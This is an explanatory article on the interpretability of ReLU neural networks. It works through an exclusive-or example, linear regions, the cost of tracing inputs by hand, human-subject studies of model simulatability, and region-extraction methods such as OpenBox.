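# Why piecewise-linear neural networks are hard for people to follow

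## What a ReLU network computes and what it means to follow it

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns a list of numbers into one or more other numbers through many small calculations. A training program, rather than a person, usually sets the constants in those calculations by adjusting them until the outputs match a set of examples. In many networks, the only step other than multiplication or addition is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that its possible inputs fall into finitely many pieces, and within each piece every output is exactly a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

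Each step in a ReLU network is arithmetic that a schoolchild can do, yet people soon lose track of the whole computation. It is unclear why this happens. It is also unclear what following the network would mean, because someone who can work out the output for one input may have no idea what the network does on other inputs.

### Neurons, layers and a small example

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a constant called a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies the ReLU to the total. With inputs x1 and x2, weights w1 and w2 and bias b, its output is max(0, w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b). The neuron is on when the total is positive and off otherwise.

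Neurons that receive the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. The layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers because the training data specify the final output but not what these layers should compute, according to *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. The input dimension, written d, is how many numbers the network receives. The width of a hidden layer is its number of neurons, and the depth of a network is its number of hidden layers. Definitions of depth vary. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) also counts the output layer, so a network with one hidden layer has depth 2 there.

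A network with one hidden layer, two neurons and two inputs is enough to show all of this:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- y = h1 − 2·h2

The four weights in the hidden layer all equal 1, the biases are 0 and −1, and the output y is a weighted sum with no ReLU applied.

| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
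| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

When each input is 0 or 1, the network computes the logical function exclusive-or, which equals 1 when exactly one input is 1 and equals 0 otherwise. But the inputs can be any numbers. For example, at (0.6, 0.7) the sum is 1.3, so h1 is 1.3, h2 is 0.3, and y = 1.3 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.7.

*Deep Feedforward Networks* presents this exact network, and it uses exclusive-or because a linear formula cannot compute it. As x2 goes from 0 to 1, the output has to rise when x1 is 0 and fall when x1 is 1. A linear formula gives x2 a single coefficient, which cannot be both positive and negative. The linear formula with the lowest squared error outputs 0.5 for every input.

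### Activation patterns and linear regions

The activation pattern of an input is the list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Both neurons in the example depend only on x1 + x2, so this sum determines the pattern. Both neurons are off when the sum is below 0, only h1 is on when it is between 0 and 1, and both are on when it is above 1. In the plane of x1 and x2, the borders between these patterns are the parallel lines x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 + x2 = 1, which divide the plane into three strips. Each strip is a linear region, meaning a connected set of inputs on which the network computes one linear formula (here 0, then x1 + x2, then 2 − x1 − x2).

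Only three of the four possible on-off patterns for the two neurons can occur. The fourth, with h1 off and h2 on, would need a sum that is both at most 0 and greater than 1. Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020) found the same missing pattern in a near-identical exclusive-or network with inputs of −1 and 1, described in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*. They point out that unreachable patterns like this one are partly why the number of regions does not simply double with every extra ReLU.

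Patterns and regions match one to one in the example, but they don't always. If the output were y = h1, h2 would no longer affect it, and there would still be three patterns but only two formulas. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, describe two ways this can happen. A whole layer can go to zero, which erases any differences among the neurons before it, or the formulas on either side of a border can happen to coincide. They prove that a network never has more linear regions than activation regions (the sets of inputs that share a pattern). For typical weights the two counts are close.

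Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in the research literature, some based on the neurons and some only on the function that the network computes. Their example network of six neurons has 3, 4, 5 or 7 regions, depending on the definition. A region count therefore means little unless its author says which definition is in use.

### Three tasks

The least someone could want from the example's weights is the output for one input. Tracing (0.6, 0.7) by hand takes six steps: an addition, a subtraction, two comparisons with zero, a multiplication and a final subtraction. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) proposed counting such operations as a proxy for a person's work, and tested the proxy on 1,000 people. It illustrates the count with a decision tree, a model that asks a chain of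 yes-or-no questions. One input needs 17 operations and another needs 32, because the second follows a longer branch. A ReLU network has no short branches, so a person has to work out every neuron's total for every input. The only saving is that a neuron that is off contributes nothing to the next layer.

Predicting the effect of a small change is a different task. The person already knows that y is 0.7 at (0.6, 0.7). If x1 then rises by 0.1, y falls to 0.6. The same increase at (0.2, 0.3) raises y from 0.5 to 0.6, because that input lies in the middle strip. A strip's formula is enough to predict changes that stay inside the strip, but it may be wrong for changes that cross a border. If x1 falls from 0.6 to 0.2 at (0.6, 0.7), the sum drops to 0.9, h2 switches off, and y becomes 0.9. The old formula would give 1.1. Predicting small changes therefore requires the local formula and some idea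 of how far it applies.

Slack and colleagues call this ability "what if" local explainability. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested a closely related ability, counterfactual simulation. People see an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, and then predict the model's output for an altered input.

Following a network can also mean knowing how it behaves on all inputs. The output of the example never exceeds 1, because it is 0 in the lowest strip, rises to 1 across the middle one, and falls from 1 in the highest. Tracing individual inputs could not prove this, although one trace could refute it if it were false. The output can also be negative, as at (3, 3), where it is 6 − 2 × 5 = −4, but a person who had traced only inputs made of 0s and 1s might well suppose that it always stays between 0 and 1.

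Covering every input is easy here because there are only three strips. For larger networks, a list of the regions may not help a reader even when someone can produce it. *REALM* (2026) fits simple models to groups of similar activation patterns, motivated by the concern that the exact partition can be too fine-grained to interpret.

People need to do different things with a model. Slack and colleagues describe a defence attorney whose client has received a model's risk score. The attorney may want to check that the score is correct, which means tracing one input, and may also want to argue about how slightly different facts would have changed it. A regulator might ask whether the score can ever rise when a defendant's record improves. Neither of the attorney's skills would answer that, because the question is about all inputs.

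### Lipton's vocabulary

Much of the terminology in this area comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). Lipton objected that researchers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. He separates transparency into simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters (its weights and biases) and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether anyone can prove that it converges to a unique solution.

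Stepping through the calculations means tracing one input. Lipton also describes simulatability more demandingly, as contemplating the entire model at once, which is closer to knowing its behaviour on all inputs. Later writers use the term in both senses. Slack and colleagues treat simulatability as a local property, concerning one input at a time, whereas *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) equates it with a global, holistic grasp of the model. The two senses differ even for the exclusive-or network, where a person could trace a hundred inputs correctly without noticing that the output has an upper limit.

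The meaning has since changed further. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) uses the term for how well someone predicts a model's outputs when given its explanations, which need not involve the weights. For a ReLU network with its weights on the page, the useful sense is the narrow one, a person's ability to compute the output for a given input without running the model.

Decomposability is better seen as a means to the three tasks than as a fourth task. The example is highly decomposable, since h1 is the total of the inputs (when positive), h2 is the excess over 1, and the output is the total minus twice the excess. A reader who sees this can reconstruct the strips without tracing anything. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) sets out a similar aim for much larger networks, to understand small parts in isolation so that the explanations together explain the whole.

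A person can follow a finished network without knowing how its weights came about, so algorithmic transparency matters only indirectly. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights step by step to reduce the error. *Deep Feedforward Networks* notes that gradient descent could arrive at any of several equivalent solutions to exclusive-or, depending on its starting weights.

Another common distinction is between local interpretability, which concerns a specific input and its surroundings, and global interpretability, which concerns the whole model. Tracing and "what if" prediction are local. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) defines the distinction formally for inputs of 0 and 1. A set of inputs is a local sufficient reason if fixing them at their current values determines the output, whatever values the other inputs take. It is a global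 sufficient reason if this is true whatever the current values are. For exclusive-or, neither x1 nor x2 alone ever determines the output, so only the two together are a sufficient reason, locally or globally.

Bassan and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions about computational complexity, that finding the smallest sufficient set is harder globally than locally for linear models, but harder locally for neural networks and decision trees.

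### Five suspected causes

Lipton doubted that neural networks as a class deserve their reputation for being hard to understand. He argued that a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. If he is right, the fact that a model is a neural network does little to explain why it is hard to follow, and a more specific explanation is needed.

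The nonlinearity is one possible reason the network is hard to follow. Removing both ReLUs from the example makes the output (x1 + x2) − 2·(x1 + x2 − 1), or 2 − x1 − x2, for every input. The strips disappear, and the network no longer computes exclusive-or.

Depth also makes a network hard to follow. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches on or off along a straight line if there are two inputs, or a flat surface if there are more. Hanin and Rolnick show that in deeper networks the border for a later neuron can bend where it meets the border of an earlier one, so a reader has to work out which earlier neurons are on before working out whether a later one is. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes simple networks in which the number of linear regions grows exponentially with depth.

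Widening a network can also add many regions. Two neurons allow four on-off combinations in principle, and ten allow 1,024. According to the same survey, the number of regions can be exponential in the number of neurons even at fixed depth.

The example has two inputs, but only their sum matters, so it behaves as if it had one input and three strips in a row describe it completely. When a hundred inputs matter separately, the borders cross one another in a hundred-dimensional space, and we can't draw a map of them.

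These four are hard to tell apart in practice because an extra layer also adds neurons, weights and arithmetic. A person who struggles with a deeper network may be struggling only with the longer calculation.

The fifth possible cause of difficulty is the arrangement of the weights, which can change while everything else stays the same. For example, the network h1 = ReLU(2.5·x1 + 2.5·x2), h2 = ReLU(0.8·x1 + 0.8·x2 − 0.8) and y = 0.4·h1 − 2.5·h2 gives the same output as the earlier example for every input. Its depth, width, input dimension and strips are also identical, but few readers would spot exclusive-or in it. Trained weights are seldom even this tidy. *Deep Feedforward Networks* notes that, in practice, gradient descent would usually not find clean integer solutions like the one in the earlier example.

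*Mathematical Informatics* (2026) gives a more general reason for pessimism. Most sufficiently large programs have no description much shorter than themselves, and we have no reason to expect a network with generic weights to have one. Trained weights are not generic, because training selects weights that perform a task. A trained network may therefore have a short description that is still impossible to see in its weights.

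## Tracing one input by hand

Tracing one input by hand uses every weight once, however the weights are arranged. The amount of arithmetic therefore depends on the network's shape, and someone who only wants the output for that input can ignore the arrangement.

### Counting the operations

Suppose that a network has d inputs, L hidden layers of n neurons each and one output, and that every neuron receives every value from the layer before it. A neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies d inputs by d weights, so that layer takes dn multiplications. A neuron in any later hidden layer receives n values, so each of these L − 1 layers takes n² multiplications. The output takes another n. The total number of multiplications is

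dn + (L − 1)n² + n.

There are as many additions as multiplications, because each neuron adds up its products and then adds its bias. But there are only Ln ReLU comparisons, one for each hidden neuron.

Researchers test verification programs on a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 5 inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and 5 outputs. Tracing one input through one of these networks takes 5 × 50 = 250 multiplications for the first hidden layer, 50 × 50 = 2,500 for each of the next five, and 50 × 5 = 250 for the outputs. That makes 13,000 multiplications, along with 13,000 additions and 300 comparisons with zero. If each multiplication and its addition took ten seconds, a person would need about 36 hours. The comparisons would add a few minutes, since they only involve checking for a minus sign.

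Some properties of the shape matter much more than others:

| Network (5 outputs throughout) | Multiplications | ReLU comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 6 layers of 50 | 13,000 | 300 |
| 10 inputs, 6 layers of 50 | 13,250 | 300 |
| 5 inputs, 12 layers of 50 | 28,000 | 600 |
| 5 inputs, 6 layers of 100 | 51,000 | 600 |
| 5 inputs, 2 layers of 150 | 24,000 | 300 |
| 5 inputs, 30 layers of 10 | 3,000 | 300 |

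Doubling the width almost quadruples the work, because the number of weights between two hidden layers is the square of the width. Doubling the depth slightly more than doubles the work, and doubling the number of inputs adds less than 2%. The number of ReLUs is a poor guide to how long a trace takes, because the last two rows have the same number of ReLUs as the first, but one takes eight times as many multiplications as the other.

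The number of inputs matters more when there are few hidden layers. With one hidden layer and one output, the formula reduces to n(d + 1), so doubling the inputs nearly doubles the number of multiplications. A 28 by 28 pixel image has 784 inputs, so a single layer of 50 neurons takes 39,200 multiplications, three times as many as the whole aircraft network.

The ReLUs add very little arithmetic and can even reduce the total. If half the neurons in every hidden layer are off, a person can skip their products in the next layer, and the 13,000 multiplications fall to 6,625. But the ReLUs also rule out a larger saving. Without them, someone could multiply out all the weights once and replace the network with 25 coefficients and five constants, and every later trace would take 25 multiplications.

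### Order, errors and memory

Neurons in the same layer don't depend on one another, so fifty people with calculators could share the work of a layer. In the aircraft-sized network, each person would do 5 multiplications for the first hidden layer and 50 for each later one, and five of them would do another 50 for the outputs. Those five would each do 305 multiplications in total, compared with 13,000 for one person working alone. They would still have to work through the layers in order, because nobody can finish a neuron in the second layer or any later one until all 50 values from the layer before it are ready.

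Errors also carry forward through the layers. A mistake in one first-layer neuron enters the totals of all 50 neurons in the second layer, and through them everything that follows. The person is unlikely to notice, because they have no independent idea of what the later values should be. Someone who made an average of one slip in every 10,000 multiplications would have about a 27% chance of completing all 13,000 correctly.

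Some arithmetic mistakes don't affect the result. If a neuron's total should be −2 and a person gets −3, the ReLU outputs zero either way. But if they drop the minus sign, the neuron outputs a positive number instead of zero and passes that error to the whole next layer.

Anyone working without paper also has to remember the values they have already calculated. *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing* (Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan, 2021) measured how much people can remember while they work through short programs in their heads. In one experiment, 15 people saw ten pairs such as x = 4 for two seconds each, and recalled about seven values on average. In another, people saw a program one line at a time and could not look back. Each line after the first two added or subtracted values from earlier lines, and a wrong answer ended the trial. On average, people reached the eighth line.

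Of the 101 wrong answers in that experiment, 53 could have come from mixing up two variables. Crichton and colleagues classed the other 48 as miscalculations. The caption to their chart gives a much larger gap, 70% more mix-ups than miscalculations, so the exact split is uncertain. The mix-ups tended to come later, at a median of line 7 compared with line 3.5 for the miscalculations, as one would expect if people's memories were filling up.

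A hidden layer of 50 neurons produces 50 values, and the next layer needs all of them. That is about seven times as many as these participants could remember, and they only had to remember small whole numbers. The experiment's variable names were also unrelated to their values, as the labels on hidden neurons usually are.

When participants could see the whole program, they started from the last line in 55% of trials and looked up earlier values as they needed them. They also reread lines more often when they did this. The strategy would be hopeless for a network without notes, because every hidden value feeds every neuron in the next layer. Someone who worked backwards from one output of the aircraft-sized network without recording results would have to evaluate first-layer neurons 50⁶ times, or almost 16 billion, instead of the 50 times needed with a record.

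### A worksheet experiment with 1,000 people

Slack and colleagues gave people worksheets, which removed most of the memory problem. They recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and paid them $3.50 each. Every participant received a decision tree, a ReLU network and a logistic regression (a weighted sum that a fixed curve converts into a number between 0 and 1), in random order. The network worksheet had one page per layer, with blanks for each product and total. It described the ReLU step as taking "the bigger number of 0 and Updated Total", without using the term ReLU. The last step turned the result into a yes or no.

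The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new answer. Participants could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them. They spent much less time on this "what if" question than on the original trace, which suggests that they did not repeat the whole calculation.

All the models came from synthetic data with 2, 3 or 5 inputs, so that nobody could rely on knowledge of the subject. The researchers had also planned to use 10 inputs, but people took too long in the pilot study. They chose the questions so that half the correct answers were yes and the small change altered the answer half the time. Someone who guessed, or who always assumed the change made no difference, would therefore score 50%. The analysis covers the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had really tried.

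| Model | Original input correct | "What if" correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| ReLU network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

People scored better than chance, but 60% is low when a worksheet sets out every step. If everyone who failed to trace the network correctly guessed at random, then only about one person in five traced it correctly. This estimate is rough, because people who make arithmetic mistakes are not guessing at random.

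People scored 54% on the "what if" question for networks, which was not statistically distinguishable from chance. Those who had traced the original input correctly did only modestly better. Of the 556 people who got the network's first output right, 337 (61%) also got the second right, compared with 83% for decision trees. Some of the 556 had presumably guessed the first output correctly.

People's performance on the original trace did not differ reliably between logistic regression and the network, which Slack and colleagues suggest may be because the worksheets looked so similar. But people did significantly better with logistic regression on the "what if" question. Increasing one input always moves a logistic regression's total in the same direction, whereas in a network the direction can vary, as it did in the exclusive-or example.

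The paper reproduces one completed worksheet, which shows how someone could make a mistake in the trace and still get the right answer. The inputs are −85 and −17, and the first three neurons output 206.54, 16.42 and 0. The next three have totals of −0.83, −221.19 and −85.06, so they all output 0 and the answer is no. A participant could have got any one of the first three totals wrong by 50 and still answered no. The "what if" question for this worksheet changes −85 to −89, which raises the first neuron's output to 216.22, but the later neurons still output 0 and the answer doesn't change. A reader who knew what to look for could have seen from the large negative totals that such a small change was unlikely to matter.

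### How well the data support a limit of 100 operations

The operation count that Slack and colleagues proposed was a fairly good guide to how long a trace takes. People took longer as the count rose, and some network traces took more than 30 minutes. Slack and colleagues note that participants probably kept going because they were afraid of losing their payment, and that someone with less at stake might give up.

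The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose only for decision trees. Logistic regression and neural networks showed no clear trend. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which led the researchers to suggest that people may struggle with models of more than 100 operations. But no other type of model had as many operations as those networks. The operation counts for logistic regression and for networks did not overlap, so, as the paper acknowledges, the data cannot separate the effect of a longer calculation from the effect of using a network.

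Its description of the networks is also inconsistent. The text specifies one hidden layer of three neurons, but the worksheet appears to show two. With two inputs, a network with one hidden layer takes 9 multiplications and a network with two takes 18, so it is unclear how much arithmetic people did. The researchers applied the limit of 100 to the operations in a computer program that ran each model, including the steps that fetch a value from memory, and not only to multiplications.

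The experiment also didn't vary the networks' width or depth independently. The operation count rose because the number of inputs rose, so we can't tell from the results whether 20 extra multiplications are harder in a new layer than in an existing one.

The researchers note that some participants may not have understood the worksheets. Experience affected the results of another study, *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), in which 231 people predicted a computer agent's decisions. Overall, they scored higher with a tree or a program than with a text version, but people with little computer science experience did better with the text.

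These problems make the figure of 100 unreliable, but they matter little for networks of a practical size. Even if people could manage 1,000 multiplications, the aircraft-sized network would need thirteen times as many.

### Large models without ReLUs

People can have trouble following even a model with no ReLUs or hidden layers. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people in total worked with a model of apartment prices. The model was a linear regression, a weighted sum of the apartment's features plus a constant.

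The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some used a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others used a model with eight. Half of the participants using each model could see its weights, and the other half saw only its predictions. A fifth group had no model. The two models gave the same rounded prices for the ordinary apartments in the test, so only the presentation differed. After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for new ones.

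The people who could see the two weights guessed most accurately. Those who could see all eight guessed least accurately, behind even the people who had seen no weights. A second experiment with 750 new participants produced the same pattern. The researchers had not planned the eight-weight comparison in advance, which is normally a reason for caution, but the replication makes the result more convincing.

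The experiment suggests that people stop using the weights properly long before the arithmetic becomes impossible. Eight multiplications are easy with a pencil, but participants answered on a slider and were free to estimate, so the results do not show that they could not do the calculation.

Visible weights could also distract people from the apartment itself. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where participants gave their own price before seeing the model's. It returned in the fourth, except when a message pointed out the odd combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights gave people too much to look at.

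Hidden layers add intermediate values that a reader must work out and then reuse. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, studied a similar burden in decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. Their rules described the food or medicine that would suit imaginary aliens, so participants had no relevant prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people but analysed responses from only 367, mainly because many of the others failed the practice questions.

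Introducing new concepts into the rules added around 20 seconds to people's response times, while making the rules longer added around 10. Repeating the same conditions in several rules added a few seconds at most. Surprisingly, people took longer when a concept had its own definition and name than when the full condition appeared wherever it was needed. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may make the rules harder to scan.

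A hidden neuron is like one of these named concepts because a reader works out its value in one place and uses it in another. If the comparison holds, an intermediate value takes more effort to follow than the same amount of extra length. But these concepts were short combinations of conditions, much simpler than a weighted sum of 50 numbers. None of the changes to the rules significantly affected accuracy, probably because the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed. People were less accurate on "what if" questions than on straightforward predictions.

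Few experiments have removed the ReLUs from a neural network and asked people to trace what is left. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes one. Fifteen people traced a decision tree, a list of rules and a network, all of which chose actions for balancing a pole on a moving cart. The researchers removed the network's activation functions (the nonlinear steps, such as ReLUs) and limited its weights to two possible values to make the arithmetic easier. People still took significantly longer with the network than with the tree or the list, and ReLUs can't explain the difference because the network had none. When they saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said that they would have abandoned the task. The study measured time and opinions but gives no accuracy scores.

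*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) measured accuracy as well as speed when 34 people calculated how a simulated car would accelerate and change lanes. They were faster and more accurate with a tree than with a neural network. They didn't improve with practice. The first of their three attempts was the fastest and most accurate, perhaps because they got tired or because the first question was easier. *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2019) also found that 20 university students were faster and more accurate with trees.

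All three papers promoted their own tree-based models and used small samples. Their results are still plausible, because only a tree lets a person skip most of the model.

### Recent studies of people predicting models

Newer research rarely asks people to calculate with a network's weights. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests whether a language model's own explanations help people predict its behaviour. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reports that some researchers now replace the human participants with language models, because such studies are hard to run at scale. *ReShap* (2026) asked 50 people to work out a model's decisions in the game Ms. Pac-Man, but used only a decision tree, partly to limit the mental effort.

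Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, studied a task closer to following a network. They trained small neural networks to classify wines or mushrooms from six attributes, and 340 people tried to predict the networks' answers over 27,600 trials. Participants worked from a simpler model that approximated the network, either a weighted sum, a decision tree or a combination of the two. They never saw the networks' own weights. The weighted sum helped most with wine, where the attributes had roughly linear effects, and the tree helped most with mushrooms, where the effects were more nonlinear.

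Many people also avoided exact calculation when they had only six weights. Rawshan and colleagues interviewed 24 students and found that some multiplied the values approximately, while others just looked at which attributes mattered most. Their later analysis showed that approximate multiplication was the less accurate method when the numbers were large.

Participants also had to change one attribute so that the network would give the opposite answer, and they did worse at this than at predicting its output. This task is harder than the "what if" question that Slack and colleagues used, because participants had to find a suitable change as well as predict its effect.

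A person can predict a model's decisions accurately without knowing what the model is doing. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants predicted an AI system's decisions and then described the feature they thought was responsible. Among those who received fully correct explanations, 14 identified the right feature, and 12 of these had predicted at least 80% of the decisions correctly. But other participants made accurate predictions without identifying the right feature.

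## What the nonlinearity adds

A network without ReLUs is only a long way of writing a weighted sum. To see why, put a layer's weights in a matrix W, a table with one row for each neuron and one column for each value that the layer receives, and put its biases in a list b. The layer turns its inputs x into the totals Wx + b. If these totals go straight into the next layer, the output of the two layers is

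W2(W1x + b1) + b2 = (W2W1)x + (W2b1 + b2).

The right-hand side has the form of a single layer, with weights W2W1 and biases W2b1 + b2. Any number of further layers merge into it in the same way, and the result is still an affine formula, a weighted sum plus a constant. Cinar and Gaussier (2017), in *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*, use the exclusive-or network to show students this collapse.

In the exclusive-or network, both rows of W1 are (1, 1). Multiplying out gives a coefficient of 1 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = −1 for each input and a constant of 1 × 0 + (−2) × (−1) = 2, which is the formula 2 − x1 − x2 from earlier. This formula is correct for three of the four inputs made of 0s and 1s, but at (0, 0) it gives 2 instead of 0.

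A person working forward from the inputs would need 76,500 multiplications to multiply out the aircraft-sized network, about as much work as six traces.

### One formula for each activation pattern

ReLUs prevent the layers from merging because a neuron may or may not replace its total with zero. For a known activation pattern, however, each ReLU only multiplies a total by 1 (if the neuron is on) or by 0 (if it is off). Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, write these 1s and 0s along the diagonal of a matrix D, with zeros everywhere else. Multiplying a layer's totals by D then has the same effect as applying the ReLUs. With two hidden layers, the output is

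y = W3D2(W2D1(W1x + b1) + b2) + b3,

which multiplies out to

y = (W3D2W2D1W1)x + (W3D2W2D1b1 + W3D2b2 + b3).

Both brackets contain only constants, so the network is affine again. All inputs with the same activation pattern have the same D1 and D2, so they share this formula. Each extra hidden layer adds another W and D to the product.

The exclusive-or network has one hidden layer, so its output is W2D(W1x + b1), where W2 = (1, −2):

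| Strip | Diagonal of D | W2D | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0 < x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | 1, 0 | (1, 0) | x1 + x2 |
| x1 + x2 > 1 | 1, 1 | (1, −2) | 2 − x1 − x2 |

The highest strip has the same formula as the network without ReLUs, since every neuron there is on.

Another way to get the coefficients is to multiply the weights along each path from an input to the output, skipping paths through neurons that are off, and add the products. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) describes local formulas this way. In the middle strip, the only active path from x1 goes through h1 and contributes 1 × 1 = 1. In the highest strip, the path through h2 is also active and adds 1 × (−2) = −2, which makes the coefficient −1.

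This is easy with two hidden neurons. But if half the neurons in each layer of the aircraft-sized network are on, 25⁶ active paths, or about 244 million, connect each input to each output. Multiplying the matrices gives the same total without listing the paths. *Explainable Bayesian deep learning through input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the coefficients are also the network's gradients (the rates at which the output changes with each input), which standard software can calculate. A person can therefore know a coefficient's exact value but has no practical way to see why it has that value.

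### Finding the borders

The formula alone doesn't show which inputs it covers. For that, a reader needs the conditions under which every neuron keeps its current state.

Each neuron in the first hidden layer has a total that is affine in the inputs, and it is on when that total is above zero, so its state gives a linear inequality in the inputs. Once the first-layer states are fixed, the values entering the second layer are also affine in the inputs, so each second-layer neuron gives another linear inequality. The same is true of each later layer once the states of the layers before it are fixed. The aircraft-sized network has 300 hidden neurons, so 300 inequalities describe each of its regions.

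Some of the conditions may be redundant. In the lowest strip of the exclusive-or network, h1 is off because x1 + x2 ≤ 0, which implies the condition for h2 to be off, x1 + x2 ≤ 1. The middle strip needs both of its conditions, and the highest needs only x1 + x2 > 1. The algebra also gives a formula, 2 − 2x1 − 2x2, for the pattern with h1 off and h2 on, and readers have to check the inequalities to see that no input produces this pattern.

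In deeper networks, the condition for a later neuron to be on depends on which earlier neurons are on. Sudjianto and colleagues give an example in which two first-layer neurons have totals z1 and z2. When both are on, one second-layer neuron is on if z1 + z2/4 > 0.3. When the neuron with total z2 is off, its term disappears and the condition becomes z1 > 0.3. A reader therefore can't write down the second layer's borders without first choosing which first-layer neurons are on.

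### OpenBox

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) turned this algebra into a method called OpenBox. OpenBox runs each training input through the trained network and records the activation pattern, which the paper calls a configuration. For each new pattern, it calculates the formula and inequalities. The output is a list of formulas, each with the region where it applies.

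Their networks sort inputs into classes. Each region's formula gives a score for every class, and a fixed function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Chu and colleagues offer the formula's coefficients as an explanation of the classification, and the coefficients in the inequalities as an explanation of why the input belongs to its region.

For the aircraft-sized network, working out one region would take at most 76,500 multiplications, as many as the whole network would take without ReLUs. The inequalities need no extra multiplications, because they are intermediate results of the calculation. But someone would have to repeat the calculation for each new region.

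Chu and colleagues prove that the inputs with a given configuration always form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides and no dents. Working layer by layer, as above, they show that an input has the configuration exactly when it satisfies a finite list of linear inequalities, and any such list describes a convex polytope. They count two inequalities per neuron because their method also covers activation functions whose pieces have two ends, but a ReLU needs only one. Because the region is convex, if two inputs have the same activation pattern, so does every input on the straight line between them. A reader who has checked both ends can therefore safely use the formula anywhere in between.

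OpenBox was tested on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 pixel pictures of clothing. One network distinguished ankle boots from bags, and another distinguished coats from pullovers. Each had 784 inputs but only ten hidden neurons, in layers of eight and two, and was trained on 8,000 pictures.

The researchers compared OpenBox with LIME on 600 test pictures for each task. LIME fits a simple model to a network's outputs on altered copies of an input. OpenBox reproduced the networks' predictions exactly, as the algebra guarantees. LIME's predictions differed from the networks', especially for coats and pullovers, and some of its probabilities fell outside the range from 0 to 1. Blanking out the pixels with the largest OpenBox coefficients also changed the networks' predictions more than blanking out the pixels selected by LIME.

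In a network with ten hidden neurons, OpenBox gave identical coefficients to a picture and its nearest neighbour for about half the pictures. For the rest, a reader who moved from one picture to the most similar one would need a different formula. Chu and colleagues present the result as a success, and LIME was less consistent.

The exact coefficients were not always easy to read. When drawn as images, the coefficients for boots and bags highlighted recognisable parts such as the ankle and heel, but those for coats and pullovers were cluttered. The images became clearer when the researchers trained the networks with non-negative weights, many of them zero. The researchers judged the clarity themselves and did not test it on other people.

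One region of the resulting coat and pullover network contained more than 98% of the training pictures, and that region's formula classified 89.4% of them correctly. Logistic regressions with similar constraints classified 71% and 78% of the full training set correctly. Chu and colleagues suggest that the network sets aside a few difficult pictures, which makes the rest easier to separate.

That cannot explain most of the gap, because the network used other formulas for fewer than 2% of the pictures. Even if the main formula got all of those wrong, it would still classify 88% of the full training set correctly, compared with 84.7% for ordinary logistic regression. The whole network scored 89.4%, so the ReLUs, which made it harder to describe, added at most 1.4 percentage points to its final accuracy by letting it switch between formulas.

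### When almost every input has its own formula

Sudjianto and colleagues call the same extraction "unwrapping" and built a software package for it, Aletheia. One test used a network with four hidden layers of 40 neurons and credit data from the company FICO, with 9,871 records and 35 inputs. The roughly 7,900 training records fell into 7,423 regions, so most records had their own formula. In 98% of the regions, there was only one record or all the records had the same outcome. Sudjianto and colleagues consider the formulas for such small regions unreliable. The formulas describe the network exactly, but very little data supports them.

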